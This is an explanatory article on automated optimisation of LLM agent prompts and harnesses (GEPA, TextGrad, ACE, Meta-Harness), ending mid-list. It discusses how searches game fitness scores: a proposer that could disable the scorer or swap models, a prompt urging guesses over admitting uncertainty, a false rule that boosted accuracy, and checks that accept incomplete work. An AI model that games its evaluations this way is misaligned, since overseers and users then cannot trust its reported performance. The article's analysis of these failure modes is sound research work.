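# Automated optimisation of agent prompts and harnesses, and the gaming of its fitness scores

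## What does it mean to optimise an agent's prompt or harness automatically?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. Its performance depends partly on the model's billions of numerical weights and partly on the text and code around the model, including the instructions it receives, the tools it can call and the rules for when it stops. Developers have mostly written this text and code by hand, through trial and error. Automatic optimisation leaves the weights of the agent's model unchanged and uses another language model to read records of the agent's failures and rewrite the instructions or the code. A search procedure keeps the versions that score best.

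Engineers call the surrounding part the harness, a recent term. Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, noted in *Fragments* (2026) that nobody at an industry retreat early that year had heard of "harness engineering"; by July the same series of retreats gave it a whole session.

### What a harness contains

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares language models by how well they improve agents, defines the harness as the prompts, tools, control flow, memory and orchestration code around a model. Other definitions differ slightly. *WHALE* (2026) includes the parser that turns the model's output into actions, and the policy for ending a run. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts a coding agent's harness into seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool implementations, middleware (code that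 manages context, execution and recovery from errors), skills, settings for sub-agents, and long-term memory. Sebastian Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, treats "agent" and "harness" as near-synonyms, but acknowledges that strictly the agent is the model's decision loop and the harness is the scaffold around it. It helps to distinguish the two, and to call the model that does the task inside the harness the executor.

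One of the starting agents in Ursekar and colleagues' benchmark answers questions about a collection of enterprise documents. Its harness is about 130 lines of Python, with a generic system prompt (the standing instructions that the executor reads before every question), three tools, and a loop that stops after 24 turns. Suppose the tools search the collection, open a document and do arithmetic. The harness sends the executor the system prompt, the question and a description of each tool. The executor replies with a request, such as a search for some year's budget figures. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the executor again. This repeats until the executor gives an answer or the 24 turns run out. One complete run is a rollout, and its written record, with the reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and errors, is a trace.

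Somebody chose every part of this agent's setup: the wording of the prompt, how much text a search returns, what happens when the executor's request is garbled, and the limit of 24 turns. Different choices can more than double the score without changing the model's weights. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the executor, the small agent scored 0.341 out of 1. Ursekar and colleagues then put the same executor into five unmodified off-the-shelf harnesses, and the scores ranged from 0.505 to 0.734.

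### The loop

Methods vary in their details, but most of them repeat the same cycle:

1. Run the agent on a batch of tasks.
2. Score each rollout. The resulting number, by which the search keeps or discards versions, is the fitness score.
3. Read the traces, especially of the failures. A diagnosis in words of why a rollout failed is reflective feedback.
4. Propose a change. The model that does this is the proposer; it may be the same model as the executor or a stronger one.
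5. Test the new version, called a candidate.
6. Keep the candidate if it scores better and discard it otherwise, then go round again until the budget runs out.

Ursekar and colleagues show one such search on the document answerer, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer. Its first rewrite made the agent research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers, and gave it a prompt that took account of the document collection. The next version recovered tool calls that the executor had written in the wrong place, and discouraged premature answers. The proposer then added a cheat sheet on the tables in the documents, followed by a limit of 30 turns with warnings to wrap up. The last three versions only raised the number of parallel attempts, to four, five and six. The search therefore combined bug fixes, knowledge about the task and more computation per question, and the fitness score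 credited all three without distinguishing between them.

The proposer's write access must be limited. In Lin and colleagues' system, it can edit only the harness files, and the scoring code and model settings are read-only. They point out that without such a limit, a program that edits itself could disable the scorer, swap in another model or increase the reasoning budget. Those changes would raise the score without providing any information about the harness.

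### The objective, and the score that stands in for it

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) has a clean statement of what the search is after. With the symbols changed slightly, it reads:

$$H^* = \arg\max_{H} S(H), \qquad S(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\ \tau \sim \pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(\tau, x)\,]$$

Here $H$ is a harness and $M$ is the executor. A task $x$ comes from $\mathcal{X}$, the distribution of tasks that the agent is meant to handle. The trace $\tau$ is random even for a fixed task, because language models sample their output, so $\pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of traces when $M$ runs inside $H$ on $x$. The function $s(\tau, x)$ scores one trace, usually between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the scores over tasks and runs. The search looks for $H^*$, the harness with the highest average score. Only $H$ appears under the "arg max", so the model stays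 fixed. *Meta-Harness* (2026) sets the same objective for its search over harness code. *WHALE* instead alternates between training the weights with the harness frozen and searching for a harness with the weights frozen.

Nobody can compute $S(H)$ exactly, since that would take every possible task and endless reruns. The search instead uses an estimate $\hat{S}(H)$, the average score over a limited set of cases. In *MoMHa* (2026), for instance, the stated objective is the average over 50 cases. Even then, testing a hundred candidates takes 5,000 rollouts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a method for optimising prompts, therefore defines the problem as finding the best prompts using at most $B$ rollouts.

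Nothing in these formulas guarantees that the score $S$ measures what people want. Let $Q(H)$ be the true quality of a harness $H$ over the same tasks, meaning whatever the people running the search want from it, whether or not they measure it. For the document answerer, $Q$ might require that the answer is right, that it is based on the documents, and that the agent says so when the documents do not settle the question. A simple $S$ might only compare the final answer with a stored one. A lucky guess would then get full marks, and an honest "the documents do not say" would get none when the stored answer is a number. $S$ is a proxy for $Q$, used because it is easier to measure.

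If $S$ and $Q$ are on the same scale, the error in the number that the search works with splits in two:

$$\hat{S}(H) - Q(H) = [\,\hat{S}(H) - S(H)\,] + [\,S(H) - Q(H)\,]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the score on the cases used in the search and the score on tasks in general. It includes luck and overfitting, which is improvement on the search cases that does not carry over to new ones. The second bracket is the difference between the score $S$ and the quality $Q$. A search can widen it by finding harnesses that raise $S$ without raising $Q$. This is gaming, and it can happen without anyone intending it, because the search keeps whatever scores well. Fresh cases give a better estimate of $S$, but if the same scoring rule marks them, they give no direct information about $Q$.

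### Three sets of cases

Machine learning has long guarded against overfitting by dividing the cases by purpose. Development cases are for diagnosis, so the proposer may read their questions, outcomes and traces. Validation cases are for choosing between candidates. The holdout, which most papers call the test set, is kept out of the search and used to compute the final score. Ursekar and colleagues split the document questions into 49 development, 98 validation and 99 holdout cases. Their proposer sees full traces for the development cases, only an aggregate score for the validation cases, and nothing from the holdout, which a separate server scores after the proposer has named its final candidate.

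The validation set is necessary because a proposer that has read 49 questions can write hints into the prompt that help with those 49 and little else. A third set is necessary because picking the winner by validation score also favours lucky candidates. If an agent solves about a third of such questions, its score on 98 of them has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the candidate at the top of a long list probably leads partly by chance. Its validation score will therefore tend to overstate its ability. A score on cases that played no part in the choice does not have that bias.

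Papers differ in how they separate the data used for search from the data used for testing. Agrawal and colleagues divide their training data into a part for feedback and a part for selection, and keep a separate test set. *MoMHa* has 50 search cases that the proposer can see and 50 hidden ones. Lin and colleagues ran their search on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, and report a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on those same tasks, which is a development score in the terms above. They also ran the finished harness, unchanged, on a different benchmark of 500 software repairs, where it solved 75.6% against 75.2% for the starting harness. The two benchmarks are too different for the smaller gain on the second to show how much of the first gain was overfitting, and there is no good way to tell without a holdout from Terminal-Bench 2 itself.

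### History: 2023 and 2024

The first methods searched for a single good instruction. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) ran a prompt on a small batch of examples, asked a model what in the prompt could have caused the errors, and had it edit the prompt to fix them. They called the criticism a "gradient", after the quantity that steers the training of neural networks, and kept the four best prompts at each round. The method, ProTeGi, improved initial prompts by up to 31%. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which gave the model no criticism, only the 20 best earlier instructions with their scores and a few example problems, and had it write eight new instructions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem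 step-by-step", which scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the best-known handwritten phrase, "Let's think step by step". *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) kept a population of prompts and had the model rewrite both the prompts and the instructions for rewriting them. It reached 83.9% with the same model solving the problems. Results depended on the model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reports that with Llama 2 70B the optimised instruction scored 28.0% on GSM8K, compared with 39.4% for the handwritten phrase, although the 7-billion-parameter version gained about five points.

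Useful systems often chain several model calls, and a second line of work optimises the prompts across the whole chain. In *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a programmer declares each step's inputs and outputs and supplies a few training inputs and a metric. A compiler then produces the prompts, mainly by running the program and reusing successful traces as worked examples. The paper compares writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand, and reports that compiling raised the scores of simple GPT-3.5 programs on maths problems from 33% to 82%. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) optimises the instructions together with the examples. This is difficult because the metric scores only the final output, so it is unclear which of several prompts caused a failure. The paper's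 optimiser, MIPRO, fits a statistical model to past trials to predict which combinations of instructions and examples will do well, and it beat the baseline optimisers on five of seven programs.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) used written feedback to address the credit problem. A model criticises the final output, and the criticism passes back through the system so that each component gets advice based on what went wrong after it. In the paper's illustration, a reasoning prompt's score rises from 77.8% to 91.9%. GEPA (2025) combined written diagnosis of traces with evolutionary search, and the 2026 systems extended the search from prompts to all of the harness's code.

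### Why change text and not weights

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which also runs the agent and scores it but then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on the open model Qwen3 8B. GEPA did better by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts than the 24,000 GRPO used. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning reduces each rollout to one number, whereas a language model can read the trace, find details such as a compiler's error message or a search that returned nothing, and draw a general lesson. This seems plausible to the extent that the traces show what went wrong. The comparison covers only one small model, so the factor of 35 may not generalise.

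Another reason to optimise the prompt is that the owners of many of the strongest models do not let customers retrain them. Anyone with an account can still send a different prompt through the API, the interface that programs use to call the model. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed MIPRO for this situation, so it needs neither the model's weights nor the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.

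Optimising text also produces a result that a person can inspect. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, the starting prompt for a search step is a single line asking for a query. The optimised version fills most of a page and includes advice to search for the wider region if the question is about that region but the first document has the population of a small parish. Anyone can check that advice or delete it. But people can't always tell from reading a prompt why it scores well. The *Promptbreeder* prompt that reached 83.9% on GSM8K was the single word "SOLUTION". Yang and colleagues found that "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, although it combines two instructions that scored 71.8% and 60.5% separately.

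## How does reflective prompt evolution work?

GEPA is short for Genetic-Pareto. "Genetic" refers to creating new prompts from old ones, and "Pareto" to the rule for choosing which old prompts to build on. Researchers were still publishing changes to individual steps of its loop in October 2026. GEPA rewrites only prompts, while *Meta-Harness* and similar systems apply the same kind of loop to code.

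### One iteration

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on tasks including HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their agent is a chain of model calls. Some write search queries, some summarise the retrieved articles, and the last one answers the question. Each call has its own prompt, and a candidate is the whole set of prompts. The proposer can read the 150 training questions but not the 300 validation questions. The search begins with a pool of one candidate, the plain starting prompts, and runs it on all the validation questions.

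GEPA then picks a parent from the pool, by a rule explained below, and selects one of its prompts to revise, taking each in turn. It draws three training questions, called the minibatch, and runs the parent on them. A feedback function scores each rollout and returns text, which for HotpotQA lists the relevant articles the agent has yet to find at each stage. The proposer receives the current prompt, the traces and this feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt. GEPA creates a child by copying the parent and swapping in the new prompt, then runs it on the same three questions. If the child's average score beats the parent's, the child joins the pool and GEPA runs it on the 300 validation questions. Otherwise GEPA discards it and starts again with another draw.

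The short standing request to the proposer asks for a detailed description of the task, any general strategy that worked, and all "niche and domain specific factual information", because the executor may not have that information later. This helps explain how a one-line starting prompt can grow to fill a page. It also means the proposer is instructed to copy facts from the training cases, which helps if new cases need the same facts but can lead to overfitting if they don't.

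A rejected child uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 306, so the minibatch test saves a lot of money, but it is very noisy. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and parent and child each have a 50% chance of getting any question right. The child will still beat its equally good parent on three questions about 34% of the time. If the child's chance is instead 70%, it will fail to beat the parent about 46% of the time. The test is also biased towards the child, because the proposer has just read those three questions. Accepted children then go through a more serious comparison on the validation set.

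Two later papers try to improve this step. *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that GEPA shuffles its training examples without regard to the parent's weaknesses, although a minibatch of three may shape a prompt that affects the whole task. It keeps most of the random minibatch and adds examples aimed at those weaknesses. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) criticises GEPA for making one proposal at a time and for wasting rollouts when the parent answers all three questions correctly, which leaves the proposer no failure to fix. The paper's variants explore several parents and minibatches at once and use 20 full validations, compared with GEPA's 30. Between them, the variants lead on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, though testing several variants against one method gives them more chances to come first.

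### Choosing a parent

The obvious rule is to revise whichever candidate has the best average. Agrawal and colleagues tried this, and in the run they illustrate, the search found a better prompt at the first revision and then spent the rest of its budget failing to improve it. GEPA instead looks at which candidate did best on each validation case. Here is a small example with three candidates and four cases:

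| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Tasks topped | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.550 | 2 | 2/5 |
| B | 0.4 | **0.8** | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0.525 | 2 | 2/5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.625 | 1 | 1/5 |

A and B tie on task 3, so both get credit for it. If $f_k$ is the number of tasks on which candidate $k$ has the top score, ties included, GEPA picks it as the parent with probability

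$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Before counting, GEPA removes any candidate that another one makes redundant. For example, it would remove a candidate D with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. D would share the top score on task 3 with A, but A also has the top score on another task and scores at least as well as D on the rest.

C has the best average, so the obvious rule would choose it every time, and the search would be stuck if the proposer couldn't improve it. Under GEPA's rule, four iterations in five start from A or B, because a candidate with a lower average may still contain part of a better prompt. A's prompts score 0.9 on task 1, which C never reaches. A revision that raised A's score on task 2 from 0.2 to 0.8 without lowering its other scores would bring its average to 0.70, well above C's.

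Under this rule, a candidate with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.55 would have a higher average than A, B or C, but GEPA would never choose it as a parent because it doesn't have the highest score on any task. If the executor gets a task right by luck on its only validation run, the candidate keeps the credit for the rest of the search. Where answers are only right or wrong, a candidate has the highest possible score on every task it solves. Its chance of selection then depends mostly on how many tasks it solves (pruning aside), which brings the rule closer to choosing by average.

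Pareto selection seems to help. With Qwen3 8B running the prompts, the starting prompts averaged 48.9 over four tasks. GEPA reached 54.9 when it always revised the best candidate, and 61.3 when it used Pareto selection to choose which candidate to revise. On these figures, this change in selection method accounts for about half of the total gain.

### Merging candidates and picking the winner

GEPA can also produce a child by merging two candidates, which is useful when one line of descent has improved the search queries and another has improved the final answer. The two must share an ancestor, score at least as well as that ancestor, have changes to different prompts since then, and have survived the Pareto pruning. GEPA starts from a copy of the ancestor and adds the changed prompts from each descendant. If a prompt changed in both, it uses the higher scorer's version. These conditions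 seldom hold, and Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per search.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. In the example above, that is C, even though it was the least likely of the three to be chosen as a parent. GEPA therefore uses the per-task scores to guide its search but selects the final candidate by average score alone.

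### Results against GRPO and MIPROv2

The two main comparisons are with methods that learn from scores. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, runs a group of rollouts on each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It ran 12 rollouts on each of four tasks at every step for 500 steps, a total of 24,000.

MIPROv2, the current version of MIPRO, combines prompt parts without changing the model's weights. First, a model writes candidate instructions for each call in the chain, and the optimiser collects worked examples as DSPy does. Agrawal and colleagues used 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. If both calls in a two-call program have that many to choose from, there are about 105,000 combinations, far too many to test. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues therefore score combinations on small samples of cases. A statistical model then estimates which choices appear more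 often in high-scoring trials than in low-scoring ones, and the optimiser tries those next. This stage uses only the scores and doesn't examine the traces to find out why a combination failed.

MIPROv2 used between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts, depending on the task, and GEPA had the same budget to within about 10%. The table shows holdout scores for HotpotQA and three other tasks. IFBench tests whether the agent follows constraints such as using a word at least three times. In HoVer, the agent must find all the articles needed to check a claim. In PUPA, it must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details.

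| Executor | Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Starting prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.9 |
| | GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| | MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| | GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| | GEPA with merging | 64.3 | 28.2 | 51.7 | 86.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Starting prompts | 38.0 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 52.7 |
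| | MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| | GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 67.0 |
| | GEPA with merging | 65.7 | 56.0 | 56.7 | 96.5 | 68.7 |

The first preprint covered only these four tasks and reported an average lead over GRPO of 10 points. The version Agrawal and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 adds two sets of maths problems, and the average lead falls to 6 points. On one of those sets, AIME 2025, which comes from a school competition, GRPO scored higher, by 38% to 32%. The agent for that task is a single model call with no searches or tools, so there is less for a page of instructions to fix. But the set has only 30 problems, each counted five times in the score, so a six-point gap is weak evidence either way.

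GRPO also looks surprisingly weak on HotpotQA, where 24,000 rollouts raised its score by only one point. Agrawal and colleagues tried several GRPO settings by hand, and they found a similar gap on a shorter version of HoVer when GRPO trained all the weights rather than just a small add-on. Better tuning might still improve GRPO's results.

The claim of "up to 35 times fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Of these, 79 were on training cases and 599 were on validation cases, about enough to test the starting prompts and one accepted revision on all 300 validation cases. The search therefore apparently found its best prompt at the first accepted revision. That prompt beat GRPO by 2.7 points, GEPA's smallest lead on the four tasks. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA led by 19 and 14 points, it needed 6,438 and 6,858 rollouts, each a little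 over a quarter of GRPO's total. The project's GitHub page, gepa-ai, advertises 100–500 evaluations. That is roughly what GEPA needed to match GRPO's best validation score on three of the four tasks, but well short of what it needed to find its best prompt.

According to the conference abstract, GEPA beats MIPROv2 by over 10 points. On the four tasks above, its average lead is about 6 points with Qwen3 8B and 7 with GPT-4.1 mini, so the abstract's figure can't be the average for those tasks. GEPA's prompts are also up to 9.2 times shorter, because MIPROv2 fills its prompts with worked examples.

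Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by almost 2 points and lowered Qwen3 8B's by almost 4. Most of Qwen3 8B's loss came from IFBench, where the merged prompts scored 28.2, well below the starting prompts. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges and the share of the budget they used, which were the same for both models. IFBench's holdout also contains kinds of constraint that are absent from its validation cases, so a good validation average was a less reliable sign of a good holdout score.

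### TextGrad: criticism passed back along the chain

In GEPA, the proposer receives a call's traces and the final outcome together and uses them to choose what to change. TextGrad splits this into many smaller requests. *TextualVerifier* (2025) describes how TextGrad represents an agent as a graph in which each piece of text, such as a prompt, query or answer, is a node with edges to whatever depends on it. TextGrad passes criticism backwards along these edges.

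Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, spell this out for one prompt $\theta$, which leads to an answer $\hat{y}$ with an evaluation $L$. One request asks how to change the answer so as to improve its evaluation. The next asks how to change the prompt so that the answer improves in that way. A last request has the model rewrite the prompt on that advice. The analogy is with the chain rule in calculus:

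$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}$$

Each piece of feedback is a paragraph of advice rather than a derivative. In a longer chain, criticism of the answer becomes criticism of the summary, then of the search query, and finally of the prompt that produced the query. Some information can be lost along the way. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) notes that TextGrad, as its equations define it, criticises one input to a step without considering the others. If an answer draws on two summaries, for example, the advice about one ignores what the other already covers.

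Melcer and colleagues also tested whether the chain of requests matters. They replaced it with a single request for a better prompt, based on the same evaluation, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. The chain did significantly better only on the logic puzzles, and only when the search accepted every revision without checking it on a validation set. This is evidence against taking the calculus analogy too literally. But their agent has one prompt, and TextGrad is mainly meant to assign blame among several components, so the experiment does not test it where it should help most.

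### ACE: a growing playbook

GEPA and TextGrad rewrite prompts, whereas ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) adds to a list. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how rewriting can go wrong, using an earlier method in which a model rewrites all of its notes after every task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated apps such as email, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% without any notes.

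ACE avoids this by never asking a model to rewrite the whole text. After the executor attempts a task, a second model, the Reflector, extracts lessons from the trace, and a third, the Curator, turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a "playbook" that the executor reads before each task. Every entry has an identifier, a lesson, and two counters for how often it helped and misled. The executor should prefer entries with a good record and cite the identifier of any entry that influences a decision, according to its instructions as printed in *AgentStream* (2026), which tests ACE among other agents that learn as they go. The system also periodically removes near-duplicate entries.

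With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA reached 46.4. The gap was smaller with other models. ACE scored 40.5 to GEPA's 37.7 with GPT-OSS-120B, and 60.2 to 56.2 with GPT-5.1 on the easier half of the benchmark. The two scored almost the same on a set of database queries. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that short instructions often work better for tasks like HotpotQA. A long playbook also costs more to run. On AppWorld it more than doubled the text the executor had to process, although most of that text is the same every time and providers charge less for repeated input.

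ACE also adopts lessons without first testing whether they raise the agent's score. GEPA used 1,026 of its 1,455 rollouts on AppWorld for validation, whereas ACE adds a lesson if the Reflector and Curator judge it worthwhile. The counters provide some correction later, but they depend on the executor's own judgement of which entries were useful. ACE therefore relies more heavily than GEPA on the quality of its written feedback.

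### What written feedback adds

A score of zero on a HotpotQA question could result from a bad search query, a summary that left out the key fact, or a misreading at the end. A list of the articles still missing after each search narrows down the cause. PUPA's score combines answer quality with the amount of personal information leaked, so a middling total could come from a good answer with a leak or a poor one without. GEPA's feedback gives the proposer the two parts separately, showing which one needs work.

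The evidence that this text causes the gains is mostly indirect. GRPO and MIPROv2 learn from scores, but they differ from GEPA in many other ways. In a narrower test, Melcer and colleagues compared asking a model to improve a prompt with no data and with feedback on real attempts. Feedback led to better results on the arithmetic, and on the logic puzzles when the search skipped validation.

Failed attempts alone may not give the proposer enough information. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) looks for an earlier successful attempt at the same task and places it beside the failed one for comparison. If it finds no suitable success, it adds no example, on the grounds that a misleading one is worse than none.

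Feedback can also reveal how the scoring works. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA's feedback names each component of the score and includes a model judge's reasons for marking down the weakest citations. A proposer can use those reasons to improve the citations or to find out what the judge scores highly. One question-answering prompt in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) warns the executor that an empty response scores 0 and adds, "A reasonable guess massively outperforms silence." That is sound advice for raising the score but bad advice if the user would rather know that the agent was unsure. Instructions that exploit a loophole in the scoring rule can get into a prompt in the same way.

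### When the feedback is wrong

Melcer and colleagues gave the proposer wrong answers to learn from. For the science questions, they marked the next option in the list as correct, and for the arithmetic, they added a random number to the true result. Accuracy on new questions did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles when the search accepted every revision. Even after 100 steps of training on wrong answers, the agent had not learned to give them. They attribute most of the benefit to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit, and little of it to the details of any particular question.

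This is only partly reassuring, because the experiments could reliably detect only large effects, and the versions with a validation set had just five trials each. GEPA's feedback is also more specific than marking an answer right or wrong, so a false list of missing articles might do more damage than a false answer key.

ACE's results depend much more on the kind of feedback it gets. On AppWorld it did almost as well without the correct answers (57.2, compared with 59.4), because the agent runs code there and can see when the code fails. FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial documents, provides no such signal when a label is wrong. With the correct answers, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%; without them it reached only 71.1%. When it also had to learn while working through the test questions, without answers, accuracy dropped to 67.3%, below the starting level. Zhang and colleagues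 attribute such losses to misleading lessons accumulating in the playbook. When they deliberately added harmful lessons, ACE stayed above the starting level unless every update was harmful.

False feedback can also raise the score. In Melcer and colleagues' logic puzzles, the executor must work out which of several people are telling the truth, and sometimes the right answer for a person is "unknown". In one set of trials, the evaluations came from a language model acting as critic instead of from the stored answers. The executor answered "unknown" for all three people in one puzzle, and the critic declared all three truthful, although one was indeterminate. The next request included this mistake as a general lesson, and the new prompt stated that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

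This prompt was one of the best in the study. When Melcer and colleagues tested its eight parts separately, the part with the false rule made a clear difference to accuracy. Most of the executor's "unknown" answers were mistakes, so a near-ban on them helped more often than it hurt. When the search received the correct answers as feedback, it usually produced a milder and truer instruction to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The executor often only partly followed this instruction, gave up early and scored lower.

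## How does the search extend from prompts to the agent's whole code?

GEPA, TextGrad and ACE change only the text that the executor reads. That text can include an instruction to check arithmetic, but the program that runs the executor has to be edited to give it a calculator, save its notes between steps or stop it from repeating a failed command. Since about 2024, researchers have extended the search to that program.

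### What changes when the candidate is a program

Searching over an agent's whole code involves far more candidates than searching over its prompts. *HARBOR* (2026) describes an agent with about 40 switches, thresholds and other settings. Even with two values each, they would allow about a trillion combinations, although typically only about five of the settings make a difference on any one benchmark. Rewriting the code allows changes that no list of settings includes, and one change may require others. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a step that checks the agent's work, which may also require the agent to store more information and follow a different stopping rule.

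Each candidate also costs more to test. GEPA can drop a new prompt after six short rollouts, whereas a harness search usually runs a complete agent on every search case. Hong and colleagues ran each candidate five times on about 100 tasks, so testing 15 candidates and the starting harness took about 8,000 rollouts per benchmark. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the starting harness cost $2.29 per question, or over $1,100 for all five runs. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this cost makes searches with large populations unsuitable for people who want to tune their own harness.

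The traces from evaluating a harness are also too long to fit into one request. *Meta-Harness* estimates that one evaluation in GEPA's largest setting produces about 8,000 tokens of feedback, while one evaluation of a harness can produce 10 million. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) notes that some systems paste selected records into the proposer's prompt. Others let the proposer open the stored files itself.

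It is unclear how much freedom the proposer should have. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents that speed up software also revise their own harness while they work. On 14 tasks, they reached a speedup of 1.58 after four hours when they could edit the whole harness, and 1.35 when each revision had to stay within a preset scope. But a proposer with full access may not use it. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) normally guides its proposer through a list of edit types, starting with changes to tools and control flow. Without this guidance, 91.5% of the proposer's edits changed only text, and the score on GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated phone, fell from 62.0% to 56.9%.

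Access to the code also gives the search more ways to raise the score without raising quality. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a new retrieval rule may improve benchmark accuracy while the agent invents more of its evidence. A new checking step may raise the pass rate by accepting incomplete solutions, and a cheaper tool description may weaken the limits on what the agent may do.

### Meta-Harness: a folder for every past attempt

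Meta-Harness deals with the volume of evidence by letting the proposer look up what it needs. The proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Every earlier candidate has a folder with its source code, scores and rollout traces. The proposer searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools.

In each iteration, the optimiser reads some of the files saved from earlier iterations, works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes a few new ones. Each new harness is a single Python file of roughly 100 to 1,000 lines. A quick test rejects any that do not run. A separate script scores the rest on the search cases and saves their code, scores and traces in new folders for the next iteration. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations and takes a few hours.

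GEPA uses a fixed rule to choose which prompt to revise, whereas Meta-Harness lets the proposer build on any earlier harness, combine several or start again. During a search on Terminal-Bench 2, the proposer read a median of 82 files per iteration, of which about 41% were source code and 40% were traces. Meta-Harness suggests that this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

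If the cost of running the agent matters as well as its accuracy, the system keeps each harness unless another is both cheaper and more accurate. After the search ends, the developers score the remaining harnesses on the holdout.

### Results in three domains

The first test was text classification. The executor, GPT-OSS-120B, has to name the criminal charge that fits a case, the disease that fits a set of symptoms, or the chemicals needed to make a molecule. Labelled examples arrive one at a time, and the harness selects what to store and what to show the executor with each new case. After 40 candidates, the chosen harness averaged 48.6% on the holdout, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and added 11,400 tokens to each request, compared with ACE's 50,800. It scored higher than ACE on charges (45% to 29%) and diseases (86.8% to 77.8%) but lower on chemicals (14% to 16%). ACE was a weak baseline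 here, since a harness that showed the executor all the examples scored 40.8%. On nine other datasets not used in the search, the new harness averaged 73.1% and ACE 70.2%.

For the second test, the developers gathered more than 500,000 solved maths problems and searched for a program that would show the executor the most useful ones. They chose one of 109 candidates by its results with GPT-OSS-20B, then tried it on 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Average accuracy across five models rose by 4.7 points, from 34.1% to 38.8%. The paper calls all five models held-out, but only four were new to the program, because the developers had used GPT-OSS-20B to choose it. An ordinary keyword search over the same collection raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so most of the improvement came from having solved examples at all. The discovered program added another 1.3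 points, which is not much on 200 problems.

The third test was Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With Opus 4.6 as the executor, the best harness solved 76.4%. Terminus-KIRA, a handwritten harness that the search started from, solved 74.7%, and the best entry on the public leaderboard solved 81.8%. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the best harness solved 37.6%, and the best handwritten entry solved 35.5%. The search used the same 89 tasks, so these are development scores. The developers checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. This check would catch the crudest overfitting but would miss a general strategy that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

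### What the search found

The winning text classifier builds one long prompt in three parts:

1. It lists every valid label, so the executor knows all the possible answers.
2. For each label, it adds the stored example that most resembles the new case, judged by the words they share, with rare words counting for more.
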